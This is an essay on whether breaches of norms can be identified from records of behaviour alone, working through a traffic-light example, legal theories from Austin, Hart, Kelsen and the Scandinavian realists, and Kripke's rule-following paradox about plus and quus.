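# Can normative error be identified from behaviour alone?

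## What a breach is, and what a record of behaviour contains

A norm is a standard that sorts acts into correct and incorrect, or into permitted and forbidden. Traffic laws are norms, and so are the rules of chess, the grammar of a language and the custom, in some countries, of thanking the hosts after a meal. Someone who fails to do what a norm requires commits a breach, or normative error, even if the failure is common or nobody notices or punishes it. A regularity is a pattern in what people, animals or machines do. Someone who usually dines at seven and tonight dines at ten has departed from a pattern, but that doesn't show whether he did anything wrong.

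A norm that people mostly follow produces a regularity, so the two are hard to separate in practice. This difficulty arises in several fields. Legal theorists have asked whether a law is anything more than regular obedience. Psychologists sometimes mark a piece of reasoning as mistaken even though most people reason that way, and developers of AI systems score outputs against answers that somebody wrote down as correct. All of them start from a behaviour record, which contains the observed acts and their circumstances but doesn't label which acts are correct. Can such a record show that an act was a mistake, without a standard of correctness from elsewhere?

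### One junction, three counts of error

Suppose an observer watches a junction and counts 1,000 drivers who meet a red light. Of these, 970 stop and 30 drive on. The observer also notes that 28 of the 30 drive on when the junction is clear of cross traffic, and 2 when it is not.

On one reading of this record, the drivers are subject to the norm "stop at red", and 30 of them broke it. But the record fits the norm "stop unless the junction is clear" just as well, in which case there were 2 breaches and the other 28 drivers did nothing wrong. It also fits a mere habit of stopping, with no norm, in which case 30 drivers did something unusual but nobody committed a breach. All three readings fit the same thousand acts and differ only in how many of them count as errors.

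Finding out how often the junction was clear would make one reading more plausible than the other, but it would not settle which is right. If the junction was clear for only 30 of the drivers, then 28 of those 30 drove on when they safely could, which looks like a recognised exception. If it was clear for 600, then 572 drivers waited at an empty junction, which looks like respect for a rule with no exception. But "stop unless the junction is clear" only permits driving on, so a cautious driver who waits anyway complies with both norms. The breach counts therefore stay at 2 for the norm with the exception and 30 for the norm without it, however often the junction was clear.

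Anyone with a driving licence will say that the first reading is correct, at least as a matter of law. They know this from a driving lesson, a printed code or a fine, none of which is among the thousand acts.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the traffic light to make a related point. *On Hart's Ways* (Finnis 2007) quotes a passage in which Hart distinguishes taking a red light as a sign that others will stop from taking it as a signal for oneself to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. An observer who takes it only in the first way may still predict the traffic well. Hart called this the "extreme" external point of view. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* explains that such an observer ignores the beliefs and attitudes of the people he watches, and can only record how often they comply and whether penalties follow when they do not. Even this slightly overstates what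 he can record, since he must already know the rule to count an act as compliance.

### Where the permitted acts come from

The general form is simple. Let $B$ be the set of observed acts, each taken together with its circumstances, and let $N$ be the set of acts that the norm permits, including acts that nobody has yet performed. The breaches are the members of $B$ that lie outside $N$:

$$\text{breaches} = B \setminus N$$

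To show a breach, a record must include the circumstances that the norm mentions, and it can omit them even when the norm is published. The British Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) uses data from automatic roadside counters. It gives no compliance figure for vans on single carriageways, because the limit for a van on those roads depends on its maximum laden weight and construction. The counters record speed but not these features, so the department cannot count the breaches.

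Usually, though, the problem is with $N$. The simplest way to get $N$ from a behaviour record is to define it as $B$, so that the norm permits whatever people do. Then $B \setminus N$ is empty for every possible record. This differs from a record in which everyone happened to comply. If all of a thousand drivers stop at red one day, the norm "stop at red" has no breaches that day, but it would have had one if somebody had driven on. With $N$ defined as $B$, that driver would only have enlarged the set of permitted acts.

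The error condition, roughly as Fix states it in *The Error Condition*, is that a principle is normative for my action only if I can err with respect to it. Philosophers disagree about how to read "can". Fix takes from Douglas Lavin a distinction between a logical reading, which requires only that some kind of action would violate the principle, and an imperatival reading, which adds that this agent must be able to perform it. Only 2% of articulated lorries exceeded the limit on British motorways in 2024, and the Department for Transport suggests that compulsory devices limiting lorries to 56 mph may be part of the reason. If such a device made speeding impossible, the speed limit would still be a norm for the lorry's driver on the logical reading, but not on the imperatival one. Fix thinks both readings are mistaken because they treat deviation as one more thing an agent can do, when it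 is a failure in exercising a capacity. The proposal that $N$ is $B$ fails even the less demanding logical reading, because no act that anyone might perform would count as a violation.

$N$ cannot be defined as what most people do, because that would allow a minority to breach the norm but never a majority. In the speed statistics, 76% of cars exceeded the limit in 2024 at the 20 mph sites in England where the counters recorded free-flowing traffic. The department warns that these sites are few and tend to lie on through routes, so the figure is a poor guide to 20 mph streets in general, but one such road is enough for the argument. On 30 mph roads, 42% of cars exceeded the limit by day and 56% between six in the evening and five in the morning. If the norm were whatever most drivers do, exceeding 30 mph on these roads would be an error at noon and correct at midnight, even though the limit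 is the same.

A further difficulty is that "what most people do" depends on how situations are grouped. Suppose the junction was clear for 50 of the 1,000 drivers, of whom 28 drove on and 22 waited. Of the other 950, 948 stopped and 2 drove into traffic. If all red lights count as one kind of situation, the majority stops and there are 30 breaches. If red lights at a clear junction are counted separately, the majority there drives on, so the 22 drivers who waited are in breach, along with the 2 who drove into traffic. That makes 24 breaches, 22 of them by drivers who did nothing illegal. The record does not contain the right grouping, so whoever interprets it has to supply one.

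The remaining option, which people actually use, is to infer $N$ from $B$ together with other evidence. Some of that evidence is visible in the acts themselves. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks how an observer who infers a game's rules from the way people play it could tell mistakes from correct play. He answers that mistakes have characteristic signs. A stranger could recognise that someone is correcting a slip of the tongue without knowing the language. A driver who rolls over the line, brakes hard and backs up gives the observer at the junction a similar sign.

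Other people's responses are evidence too. Shapiro lists three differences that Hart saw between a group's habit and its social rule. Departures from a rule draw criticism, members of the group regard that criticism as legitimate, and they treat the pattern as a common standard, whereas people can share a habit without being aware of it. So if other drivers sound their horns at the 2 who drove into traffic and ignore the other 28, that supports "stop unless the junction is clear". If the police fine whichever of the 30 they catch, that supports "stop at red". If both happen at the same junction, there are probably two norms, a law and a looser local custom, and the 28 drivers broke the law but followed the custom.

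However, horns and fines are also behaviour, so one can add them to $B$ and ask the same question again. A police officer can fine the wrong driver. To identify breaches from fines, the observer has to assume that officers mostly fine the right drivers, but what counts as right is what he was trying to find out. Trafford attributes this point to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains social norms through the ways people sanction, or penalise, each other's acts. Brandom saw that sanctioning could not itself be just a regularity or a disposition (a tendency to respond in a certain way in given circumstances), or else the original problem would arise again for the sanctions. Sanctions can still be evidence, but adding them to the record leaves open what makes a sanction correct.

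### Evidence of a norm and the norm itself

The discussion so far has involved two questions. The evidential question is whether an observer can tell, from a given record and given assumptions, what the norm is and who broke it. The constitutive question is whether the norm is anything more than the behaviour.

Knowing whether behaviour is evidence of a norm does not settle whether the norm consists in behaviour, or vice versa. Behaviour might be excellent evidence of a norm that does not consist in behaviour, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but not what a fever consists in. Somebody could also hold that a community's norm is nothing but its members' dispositions, including dispositions for circumstances that never arise, and admit that no finite record would reveal them all. Arguments in this area often go wrong by moving from one question to the other, usually from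 "we learned the rule by watching" to "the rule is what we watched". Hart was careful to keep the questions apart. On Shapiro's reading, Hart treats criticism and acceptance as conditions for a social rule to exist, not merely for it to be proper to say that a group has one. That answers the constitutive question, even if an observer also uses criticism and acceptance as evidence of the rule.

### Independent of which behaviour?

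A breach requires an independent standard, a criterion of correctness that the behaviour being judged does not itself set. But we need to specify what the standard is independent of, because it can be independent of some behaviour and still consist of other behaviour.

A driver who has stopped at every red light for twenty years goes through one today while arguing with a passenger. His past conduct and his intentions are enough to make this a slip. They provide a standard that is independent of the single act, though it may depend on everything else about him. That standard cannot show that a driver who never stops at red and never means to is in error, because his conduct is consistent. Finding fault with him requires a standard independent of his whole behaviour, and the obvious candidate is the practice of other drivers. But common practice cannot show that the whole community is in error,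 so if that is possible, the standard has to be independent of what the whole community does.

Arithmetic looks like a standard of that last kind. If everyone came to write 55 as the sum of 36 and 18, most people would want to say that everyone was wrong. But Fix uses the same two numbers to show that the correct answer depends on which operation a person is carrying out. If she is adding, 54 is right and 2 is wrong, and the reverse is true if she is dividing. An examiner who sees only the figure 2 on the page cannot mark it, because although the sum of 36 and 18 doesn't depend on anyone's conduct, whether the answer was meant to be a sum does.

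A 20 mph speed limit clearly does not depend on how fast drivers go, since otherwise 76% of them could not have exceeded it. But it may depend on what legislators, courts and police do. Legal theorists therefore distinguish a law's validity, meaning whether it is binding, from its efficacy, meaning how far people obey it and officials apply it. They disagree about how far a law can remain valid without being effective.

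### What gives way when conduct and law part

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of *Norm and Action*, distinguishes norms from descriptions by what people correct, rather than by frequencies. Laws of nature are descriptions, so if nature turns out to differ from them, scientists correct the description. The laws of a state are prescriptions, and when people disobey them, the authority behind the laws tries to correct the people.

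The same words can serve as a description or a rule. If an observer writes "drivers stop at red" in a notebook and then sees 30 drivers go through, the note is false and ought to be changed to "97% of drivers stop at red". A traffic officer with the same words in a rule book has no reason to change them. As Fix points out, driving on the left along Route 66 does not falsify the traffic laws of the United States.

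Von Wright adds that although the authority corrects conduct "in the first place", it sometimes changes the law instead, perhaps to suit what people are able or willing to do. For example, a council might raise a 20 mph limit because hardly anyone keeps to it. This resembles the scientist's revision of a description, except that the scientist discovers that the old description was false all along. On von Wright's view prescriptions are neither true nor false, so the council has made no such discovery about the old limit, and the drivers who exceeded it last year were still in breach of it.

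Tolerance of exceptions cannot be the mark of a norm, because the notebook entry "97% of drivers stop at red" is also consistent with the 30 exceptions. Von Wright makes this point about customs. Some laws of nature are statistical, so the mere existence of exceptions does not distinguish them from a custom such as thanking one's hosts. He locates the difference in how exceptions can occur, since a person can break a custom but nature cannot break its laws, even statistical ones. Customs exert what he calls "normative pressure", which shows in how a community treats members who do not conform.

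On his account, the rules of a game determine what counts as a correct move, and a person who departs from the rules of chess is either playing incorrectly or not playing chess. We say they are playing incorrectly if they wanted to follow the rules and misunderstood them, or were trying to cheat. We say they are not playing chess if they did not care about the rules or consistently followed different ones. The same choice arises for the 28 drivers at the clear junction, and it depends largely on what they were trying to do, which a list of moves does not include.

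Customs are the hard case for anyone who wants a standard independent of the record of behaviour. A statute has an author and a text, but von Wright observes that a custom comes from no authority except the community, including its past members, and that nobody needs to write it down or announce it. An observer can find only a pattern of conduct and a pattern of responses to those who depart from it. Several legal theorists have thought that law, despite its texts and courts, ultimately consists of much the same patterns.

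## Theories of law that equate a norm with regular obedience

The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin held that a law is a command. Someone commands another person by expressing a wish about that person's conduct, with both the power and the purpose to harm him if he ignores it. To be bound by the command is to be liable to that harm. Austin counted only a sovereign's commands as law, and he identified the sovereign by two habits. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* (Adams 2021) quotes his definition: most members of the society habitually obey this person or body, and this person or body does not habitually obey anyone else. An observer could check both habits by watching for long enough.

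Austin's theory leaves room for breaches, because the habit of obedience only settles who the sovereign is, and what his subjects must do depends on his orders. If he told drivers to stop at red, the 30 who went through in the earlier example disobeyed him, and they would still have disobeyed him if there had been 600 of them. So the theory doesn't let the norm permit whatever people do. Austin's critics instead doubt that habits and threats can make an order binding.

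The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State*, pointed out that a bandit's command to hand over money is not binding, even if the bandit can enforce it. Similarly, an order from a father or teacher binds a child, but a stranger's order does not, however strong the stranger is. Kelsen attributes the father's authority to a further norm, such as the norm that children ought to obey their parents. A record of who obeyed whom and who could hurt whom does not contain that norm.

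Hart made a related point about succession. Rex I has reigned for years and his people habitually obey him. He dies, and Rex II takes the throne and issues a decree. Nobody has a habit of obeying Rex II yet, so on Austin's theory his decree is not yet law, and a farmer who ignores it has broken no law. But in actual monarchies and elected legislatures, new lawgivers have authority from the day they take office. Hart's explanation is that people had already accepted a rule about who succeeds. A defender of Austin could reply that people had a habit of obeying whoever holds the throne, but identifying that person requires the rule of succession.

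### Predicting what courts will do

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law by its consequences, without reference to a sovereign. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he asked how the law looks to a "bad man" who cares nothing for morality and only wants to stay clear of the courts. Holmes said that by the law he meant prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. Segatti (2025), in *The Problem with Hart's Habits*, gives the general form of such theories: having an obligation to do something means that a judge will sanction you if you do something else.

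Hart objected that people do not use the word "obligation" to predict a sanction. Suppose the police catch one in fifty of the drivers who go through a red light. The prediction of a fine is false for the other 49, so on this theory they had no obligation to stop. But a driver can sensibly say that he had an obligation to stop and didn't because nobody was going to catch him. A defender of the theory could instead define an obligation as a raised chance of a sanction. The driver's obligation would then grow when a patrol car turned into the street and shrink when it left, even though only his risk of a fine had changed.

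Segatti thinks the predictive theorist can give a better reply by appealing to habits. People who have suffered punishment, or seen others suffer it, may go on complying long after they have stopped thinking about the police. The theorist can then say that an obligation is a shared habit that threats originally produced, whatever the chance of a fine tonight. This deals with the uncaught driver, at least if most drivers have the habit. But it makes the theory depend on habits again, so Hart's other arguments, about the difference between a habit and a rule, apply to it.

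Prediction is also of little use to the judge. A barrister may want to know how the court will decide, but a judge needs a reason for her decision, and a forecast of her own ruling does not give her one. As Adams puts it, legal norms justify judicial decisions rather than merely result from them. This holds even for the first decision under a new statute, when there are no earlier rulings to extend.

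If the law were simply what courts do, no court could get the law wrong. Hart compared this to a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer announces. In ordinary games the scorer applies a scoring rule, and his ruling can be final and still be mistaken. Adams's legal example is a statute that increases the sentence for anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug offence. In *Smith v. United States* (1993) the Supreme Court held that a man who offered to trade a gun for cocaine had used it, which Adams treats as a misapplication of the statute. Lower courts must follow such a ruling, so the Supreme Court's mistake becomes their practice too. Holmes's bad man would be wise to take the ruling into account when planning what to do. But a lawyer can correctly predict that courts will follow the ruling and still say that it was wrong and that the Supreme Court should overrule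 it.

### The Scandinavian realists and the stolen bicycle

The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström held that the world in time and space consists of things, events and the causal regularities between them, and contains no values. According to Bjarup's *The Philosophy of Scandinavian Legal Realism* (2005), Hägerström therefore took legal rules to be patterns of behaviour maintained by force, and called the legal order "nothing but a social machine, in which the cogs are men". He thought that words such as "right" and "duty" arouse feelings and so affect what people do, but do not express concepts. His pupil A. V. Lundstedt, a law professor at Uppsala, denied that there were any binding rules and accepted only regularities of behaviour. Lundstedt wanted lawyers to stop using the words "right" and "duty", though he continued to use them himself in inverted commas.

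Members of this school nevertheless produced good arguments against identifying a legal right with a fact about conduct. Lundstedt took ownership to be the owner's favourable position, meaning her enjoyment and control of the thing. But if someone steals a woman's bicycle, he enjoys and controls it, yet he is a thief only because she still owns it.

A woman's right to her bicycle cannot consist in the protection that the state gives her, because, as Hägerström argued, the state steps in only after somebody has infringed the right. No official is doing anything about the bicycle until it is stolen. The police then return it to her because it was already hers, and they have to know who owns it before they can protect the owner.

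Karl Olivecrona, another of Hägerström's pupils, also rejected the idea that her right is her ability to take someone to court. If she never finds out who took the bicycle, she has nobody to sue, but she still owns it.

Hägerström concluded that the word "right" does not stand for anything, rather than that rights are something over and above the facts. The bicycle argument is consistent with this, since it shows only that ownership is not the same as protection. But if there are no rights, the theft does not breach anything and is just an event that is sometimes followed by an arrest. Bjarup complains that the Scandinavians define the normativity of law out of existence, and Hägerström would probably have agreed and seen no harm in it. Olivecrona's view of legal scholarship creates a more awkward problem within the school. He thought that legal scholars should tell the courts what the law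 is, rather than predict what the courts will do. As Bjarup observes, a scholar who believes that the law has no conceptual content has no legal information to give them.

### The thief who escapes

Kelsen accepted that law depends on facts about obedience but denied that it consists of them. His main example is a rule that forbids theft and requires the judge to punish every thief. If a man steals and escapes, he has disobeyed the rule and the judge cannot apply it, so the rule has no efficacy in this case. Yet it remains valid for both of them. Kelsen adds that the rule is valid "particularly" for those who steal, because their cases are the ones in which a judge has to apply it.

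Kelsen's account of how validity depends on efficacy has several parts. A single norm is valid if someone created it in the way the legal order lays down and nobody has since repealed it. But the order as a whole must be by and large effective, or none of its norms is valid. Efficacy is thus a condition of validity without being the reason for it. (Compare marriage, which ends when one of the spouses dies, although being alive is not what made them married.)

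Revolutions show how much the condition matters. Suppose a group of republicans seizes the palace and proclaims a constitution. If people then mostly conform to the new order, jurists will treat the proclamation as the founding act of a new legal system. Otherwise, it is treason under the old one. Kelsen also holds that a single statute loses its validity if nobody obeys or applies it for long enough. Lawyers call this desuetude, and Kelsen regards it as a custom that repeals the statute. But he points out that such a statute was valid for a considerable time while it was ineffective, so validity and effectiveness still differ.

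Kelsen sets an upper limit on conformity as well as a lower one. If everyone's conduct always conformed to a social order, its fundamental norm would be "You ought to do what you actually do". He calls such an order meaningless, since nobody needs to prescribe what happens anyway. An order would be equally meaningless if conduct contradicted it always and in every respect. The upper limit is close to the error condition of the previous section, but Kelsen applies it to whole legal orders and ties it to the lower limit. He gives no figures for either.

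For the same reason, he thinks every attempt to define validity as efficacy must fail. Conduct can be legal or illegal only if there is something other than conduct for it to agree or conflict with. The conflict is not logical, since "he ought to tell the truth" and "he is lying" can both hold at once.

Kelsen's separation depends on an assumption. To explain why it is lawful to keep a man in prison, he cites a judge's decision, then the criminal statute behind it, then the constitution behind the statute, and then any older constitutions back to the first. No enactment lies behind the first constitution, so jurists simply presuppose that one ought to behave as its framers laid down. Kelsen calls this presupposition the basic norm. Hägerström thought the scheme amounted to a belief in magic, because it has people creating rights and duties by uttering words. Kelsen's defence is that he has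 only made explicit what lawyers assume whenever they treat something as valid law. That may be true of lawyers, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that they are entitled to the assumption. What lawyers presuppose also depends on the facts, since they presuppose a different basic norm after a successful revolution. So on his theory an observer can tell from conduct which legal order is in force, but no conduct is legal or illegal until somebody presupposes that the order is binding.

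### What efficacy measures

Kelsen's argument can be made more exact. Let $C$ be the set of recorded acts in circumstances that the norm covers, and let $N$, as before, be the set of acts that the norm permits. Leaving aside whether officials apply the norm, its efficacy is the proportion of those acts that conform to it:

$$E(N) = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|C|}$$

Defining a norm $N$ as its own efficacy is circular, like defining a target as the proportion of shots that hit it. $N$ appears on the right-hand side of the definition, because nobody can work out a norm's efficacy without first knowing what it permits.

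Efficacy alone doesn't identify the norm in force. In the thousand acts at the junction, "stop at red" has an efficacy of 0.970, "stop unless the junction is clear" has 0.998, and "do whatever you do" has 1. If the norm in force were the one with the highest efficacy, it would always be "do whatever you do", which nobody can break. If every norm above a threshold of, say, 0.95 were in force, all three would qualify. Kelsen's upper limit excludes "do whatever you do", but efficacy doesn't settle which of the other two is in force, and so whether there were 30 breaches or 2.

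The circularity defeats only the claim that efficacy gives a norm its content. A theorist can first state the content, such as "stop at red", and then say that this norm exists in a society only if people mostly conform to it. This is not circular, and the more careful reductive theories take this form.

### Adding sanctions, feelings and dispositions

The sociologist Theodor Geiger proposed a theory of this type, which Ross (1968) describes and attacks in *Directives and Norms*. On this theory, the norm "in situation $s$, do $b$" exists in a society if, in most cases of $s$, either people do $b$ or others sanction them for not doing it. If 970 drivers stop and the police fine 20 of the remaining 30, then 990 of the 1,000 cases involve either obedience or a sanction. In principle, an observer can establish all of this from the outside.

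Alf Ross, a Danish jurist who belonged to the same movement as Hägerström, thought that it could not be done. His best example is income tax. A person who earns a certain amount regularly receives a demand for money, just as a person who speeds does. If every unwelcome response counts as a sanction, most cases of earning that income meet with one, and Geiger's definition yields a norm against earning it, although hardly anybody complies. Customs duties would likewise be fines for importing goods, and the compulsory treatment of the insane would be a punishment for becoming insane. What distinguishes a fine from a tax is the disapproval that it conveys, and a record that leaves out what the response means to people will not show the difference. (Sanctions are also subject to norms, which starts a regress.)

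Ross also argues from changes in the law. A judge may punish illegal abortions for years and then suddenly stop because the legislature has passed a new statute. No regularity in her past decisions would have predicted this. Explaining the change by a habit of obeying the legislator raises the problem of Rex II again, because elections replace the legislature's members. Even the constitution can change. Ross says that the judge's conduct makes sense only if we assume that she feels allegiance to the constitution and to the recognised sources of law. He grants that Geiger's method suits an anthropologist describing a slowly changing custom, such as eating with chopsticks, but it does not suit a legal system, which people change on purpose.

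Ross himself defines a norm as a directive, meaning the idea of an action put forward as a pattern to follow, and says it exists in a society if people generally follow it and feel bound by it. The requirement that they feel bound is meant to exclude regularities that no one would call norms. People carry umbrellas when it looks like rain, bricklayers build walls by traditional methods, and Danes in certain circles serve mustard with boiled cod, all without any sense of obligation. Someone who feels bound has an impulse to act even when he has nothing to fear, and this impulse does not come from his interests and may go against them. Ross calls this the experience of validity and insists that the term refers only to a psychological phenomenon.

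This is a considerable improvement, because the directive has a content of its own and a person can therefore fail to do what it says. Ross can also deal with laws that most people ignore. Most cars broke the limit at the 20 mph sites in the British speed statistics, so if the norm were addressed only to drivers, it would fail his requirement that people generally follow it. But he holds that legal rules are, logically, directions to officials. The section of the Danish criminal code on manslaughter, for example, states the sentence for a person who has killed and leaves the citizen to infer the prohibition. If the courts generally convict the speeding drivers who come before them, and feel bound to, then the limit exists as a norm for the courts, and the driver's duty follows from that norm.

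A theory like this still builds norms out of facts, but it no longer tries to infer them from behaviour alone. Kelsen would distinguish feeling bound from being bound. Suppose that parliament repeals a statute but, because of a failure of communication, every judge keeps applying it in good faith. Ross's two conditions are met, so the repealed statute still seems to exist as a norm. He could reply that the judges' deeper allegiance is to the constitution, under which the repeal took effect, so they are making a mistake by their own standards. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the standard depend on what the constitution provides rather than on what the judges feel about the particular statute.

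The Argentine legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin kept the reference to courts but replaced the feeling with a disposition. On his account, a norm is effective if courts would apply it whenever the conditions for doing so arose. A rule can therefore be effective before anyone has broken it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This helps with several of the earlier objections. Even if nobody has stolen a bicycle, it is already true that the courts would order its return to the owner if someone did. The account also covers the escaped thief, because the court would have convicted him if the police had brought him in.

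Bulygin offers this as an account of efficacy, and for that purpose it is better than counting past decisions. But it would not work as an account of what the norm requires. To apply a rule is to decide as the rule directs, so "the courts are disposed to apply it" already depends on what the rule requires. An account that described only the decisions the courts are disposed to reach would avoid mentioning the rule. But those decisions would include the misreading of the firearms statute, so the account could not distinguish applying a law from misapplying it.

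### A richer notion of habit

Hart may have made his case too easily by relying on a thin idea of habit. He treats the subjects' habit of obeying Rex like a habit of going to the tavern on Saturday night, which many people happen to share. Segatti turns to David Hume for a richer idea of habit. He divides Hart's case into three challenges for a theory of habits and threats. The efficacy challenge is to distinguish a rule from mere convergence and from the expectation of a sanction. The compulsion challenge is to show that accepting a rule is more than feeling compelled. The normativity challenge is to explain why people regard criticism of a deviation as justified.

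On the usual reading of Hume, people choose whatever they expect to enjoy. Segatti begins by replacing pleasure with stimulation, meaning whatever moves a person at the moment of choice, so that people can want to do things they do not expect to like. He then redefines a habit as a bundle of impulses, expectations, skills and circumstances that makes an activity take less effort to attend to and keep doing than its alternatives. He calls a habit a social rule when it includes expectations about how one's choices will affect other people's attitudes towards oneself.

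He thinks this meets the efficacy challenge well. A habit in his sense causes regular conduct and is therefore distinct from it, so the rule is not merely the regularity. The habit also includes valuations, and a person who has it treats what others do as a standard for himself.

Segatti is equally satisfied on the question of compulsion. He calls a habit a compulsion when it makes an activity easier than the alternatives by making the alternatives harder, as with a smoker who cannot concentrate on anything until he has had a cigarette. If the habit instead makes the activity itself easier through practice and skill, leaving the person free to watch what he is doing and adjust it, Segatti calls it a commitment. Hart's rule-followers can have habits of this second kind.

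Segatti says that his account does "only decently" on normativity. A committed person can take a critical, reflective attitude to his own conduct and can be moved to make a sacrifice that he won't enjoy. Segatti does not claim to have refuted Hart. He agrees that social rules are more than compulsions and repetitive behaviour, but argues that habits are more than that too.

His modest verdict on normativity seems right, given his definitions. He writes that a rule exists whenever we can name a habit, real or imaginary, and use its valuations as standards of behaviour. At the junction we can name a habit of always stopping at red and a habit of stopping at red unless the way is clear, but we can't tell from the habits themselves which one to judge the drivers by. On his definition, a habit provides a standard only when people use it as one.

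### Whether criticism supplies the standard

Hart's own account relies on the criticism of deviations and on the attitudes behind it. Many readers have taken this as a theory of what rules are. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin summarised it as three conditions for the existence of a social rule: people regularly behave in a certain way, they cite "the rule" to explain why, and they cite it when they criticise those who do otherwise. Adams remarks that this looks circular, because it uses the notion of a rule to explain how rules exist.

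Dworkin argued that a norm can exist without a social practice that supports it. A vegetarian in a society of meat eaters may say that nobody has the right to kill animals for food. She means that people are already doing wrong, not that her society should adopt a new rule, even though its conduct and criticism both favour eating meat. If her claim is even intelligible, a duty cannot simply be an accepted pattern of conduct.

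Adams replies that Dworkin has confused two uses of "ought", a distinction Adams takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. We invoke a rule of chess when we say that a bishop ought to move diagonally, but a reason when we tell a friend that he ought to think more about other people. The vegetarian is talking about reasons, which do not depend on anyone's practice. This distinction protects Hart's account of social rules, but only by narrowing what the account covers. Both uses of "ought" allow for error, so even if criticism explained how a group comes to have a rule, it would not explain every standard by which people's conduct can be wrong.

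Geoffrey Warnock and Joseph Raz objected from the opposite direction, using practices that involve no rule. In Adams's version of their objection, pedestrians cross a busy junction only when the sign shows "WALK", and they step back from the kerb when a lorry goes by. Both are general patterns, and in both cases people criticise anyone who behaves differently and feel justified in doing so. But only the first involves a rule, since people step back from the kerb because it is dangerous not to.

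Adams does not accept that this refutes Hart. He argues that responses to reasons are fine-grained, since how far you step back depends on the size and speed of the lorry, whereas the sign shows either "WALK" or "DON'T WALK". That contrast fits the kerb example, but some reasons call for an all-or-nothing response. Nobody ought to eat any amount of a death cap mushroom, and people would criticise a friend who tried, even without a rule against it. Adams's stronger reply is that Hart was only explaining how accepting a rule differs from having a habit, and never offered a complete list of what a rule requires. But in a posthumous postscript, Hart described social rules as constituted by a practice of conduct and acceptance. Adams thinks that by then Hart had let Dworkin define his view for him.

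Whoever is right about Hart, the kerb example affects what an observer can infer. If he took criticism of deviations as proof of a rule, he would list "step back when a lorry passes" among the rules of the road. To avoid this mistake, he would need to know whether the critics have in mind a rule or the danger from the lorry.

A similar objection applies to social norms outside the law. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood reject reductive behaviourism, the view that a norm is just a pattern of behaviour. They take norms to be clusters of normative attitudes, whose function is to make people accountable to one another. A pattern of stepping back from the kerb does not make pedestrians accountable in this way. On their view, most people can also break a norm that they all accept. For example, every driver in a village might speed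 past the school while disapproving of speeding there, and observing their driving alone would not reveal the norm.

Formal law is further still from common practice. Adams imagines a society in which people evade taxes and celebrate doing so. The tax laws there may meet none of Dworkin's conditions and still be valid, because on Hart's theory a law's validity depends on its source. A by-law is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because Parliament passed it. Hart calls the rule that what Parliament passes is law the rule of recognition. No higher rule makes it valid, and it exists only because officials, above all judges, accept and use it. Like Kelsen, Hart also requires that people generally obey the system's rules.

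Raz tried to keep legal rules within the practice theory by appealing to what courts do. Even if every citizen evades tax, judges still practise the tax law. Adams finds exceptions to this too. A statute is law from the moment it takes effect, before any judge has applied it. Judges also sometimes depart from rules they accept. Suppose the courts refuse to apply a statute because it would hurt their political allies, though they know they are legally bound to apply it. According to Adams, the rule of recognition survives, just as someone remains a vegetarian if she occasionally eats meat and regards it as a lapse. He treats the courts' dispositions as evidence of the rule they accept, not as what constitutes it.

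But the judges in this example may recognise their breach "only privately", as Adams says. Other judges might sincerely come to believe that such statutes are not law, and if enough of them did, the rule of recognition would change. Both groups could issue the same judgments in the same words, but only the first would be breaking the law as they themselves understand it.

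## Rule-following and the problem of mistaken dispositions

If judges can follow different rules while issuing the same judgments, something other than their judgments must determine which rule they follow. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in terms of what a single speaker means by a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who means blue by "blue". They would be using the word correctly if they applied it to an American postbox, and incorrectly if they applied it to a ripe tomato. To mean something by a word is therefore to have a standard for using it, and we can ask what makes it this standard rather than another.

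In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He has nothing to check a new entry against except his impression that the sensation is the same as before. Wittgenstein remarks that whatever seems right to him is right, and that this only means we can't talk about "right" here. A norm that permits whatever people do has the same problem.

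### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument from Wittgenstein's remarks. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

Suppose that Jones has done many additions, but only with numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1. Then she adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, so her answer is 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He claims that by "+" she has always meant a function called quaddition, or quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out as follows:

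$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since 68 is not smaller than 57, the second line applies and the result is 5. The sceptic says that 5 is the right answer if Jones wants to go on using "+" as she used it before.

The sceptic and Jones agree on the arithmetic, including that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 and that the "quum" of the same numbers is 5. They disagree about which function her sign stood for. Her answer, like the figure 2 on the examiner's page, is right or wrong only in relation to an operation.

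We cannot tell from Jones's past answers which of the two functions she was using. Every problem she has met contains two numbers from 0 to 56, and plus and quus give the same answer to all 57 × 57 = 3,249 such problems. Even if she had answered all of them without a mistake, each answer would have been both the sum and the quum. In the earlier notation, her behaviour record $B$ lies entirely inside two different sets of permitted answers, which differ only outside $B$. A longer record wouldn't help, because the sceptic can move the point at which quus departs from plus to just beyond the largest number in it.

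Words outside arithmetic raise the same problem. Kripke's example is "tabair", which applies to any table not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is there. A person who has never been to Paris may have used "table" in a way that fits both the meaning table and the meaning tabair.

Jones might answer that she had a rule for addition in mind all along. The rule was to count out a heap of marbles for each number, push the heaps together and count the result. But the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which agrees with counting except for heaps larger than any she has handled. Any further instruction about how to count could be reinterpreted in the same way. Wittgenstein had put the difficulty as a paradox: if every course of action can be made to accord with a rule, it can also be made to conflict with it, so there is neither accord nor conflict.

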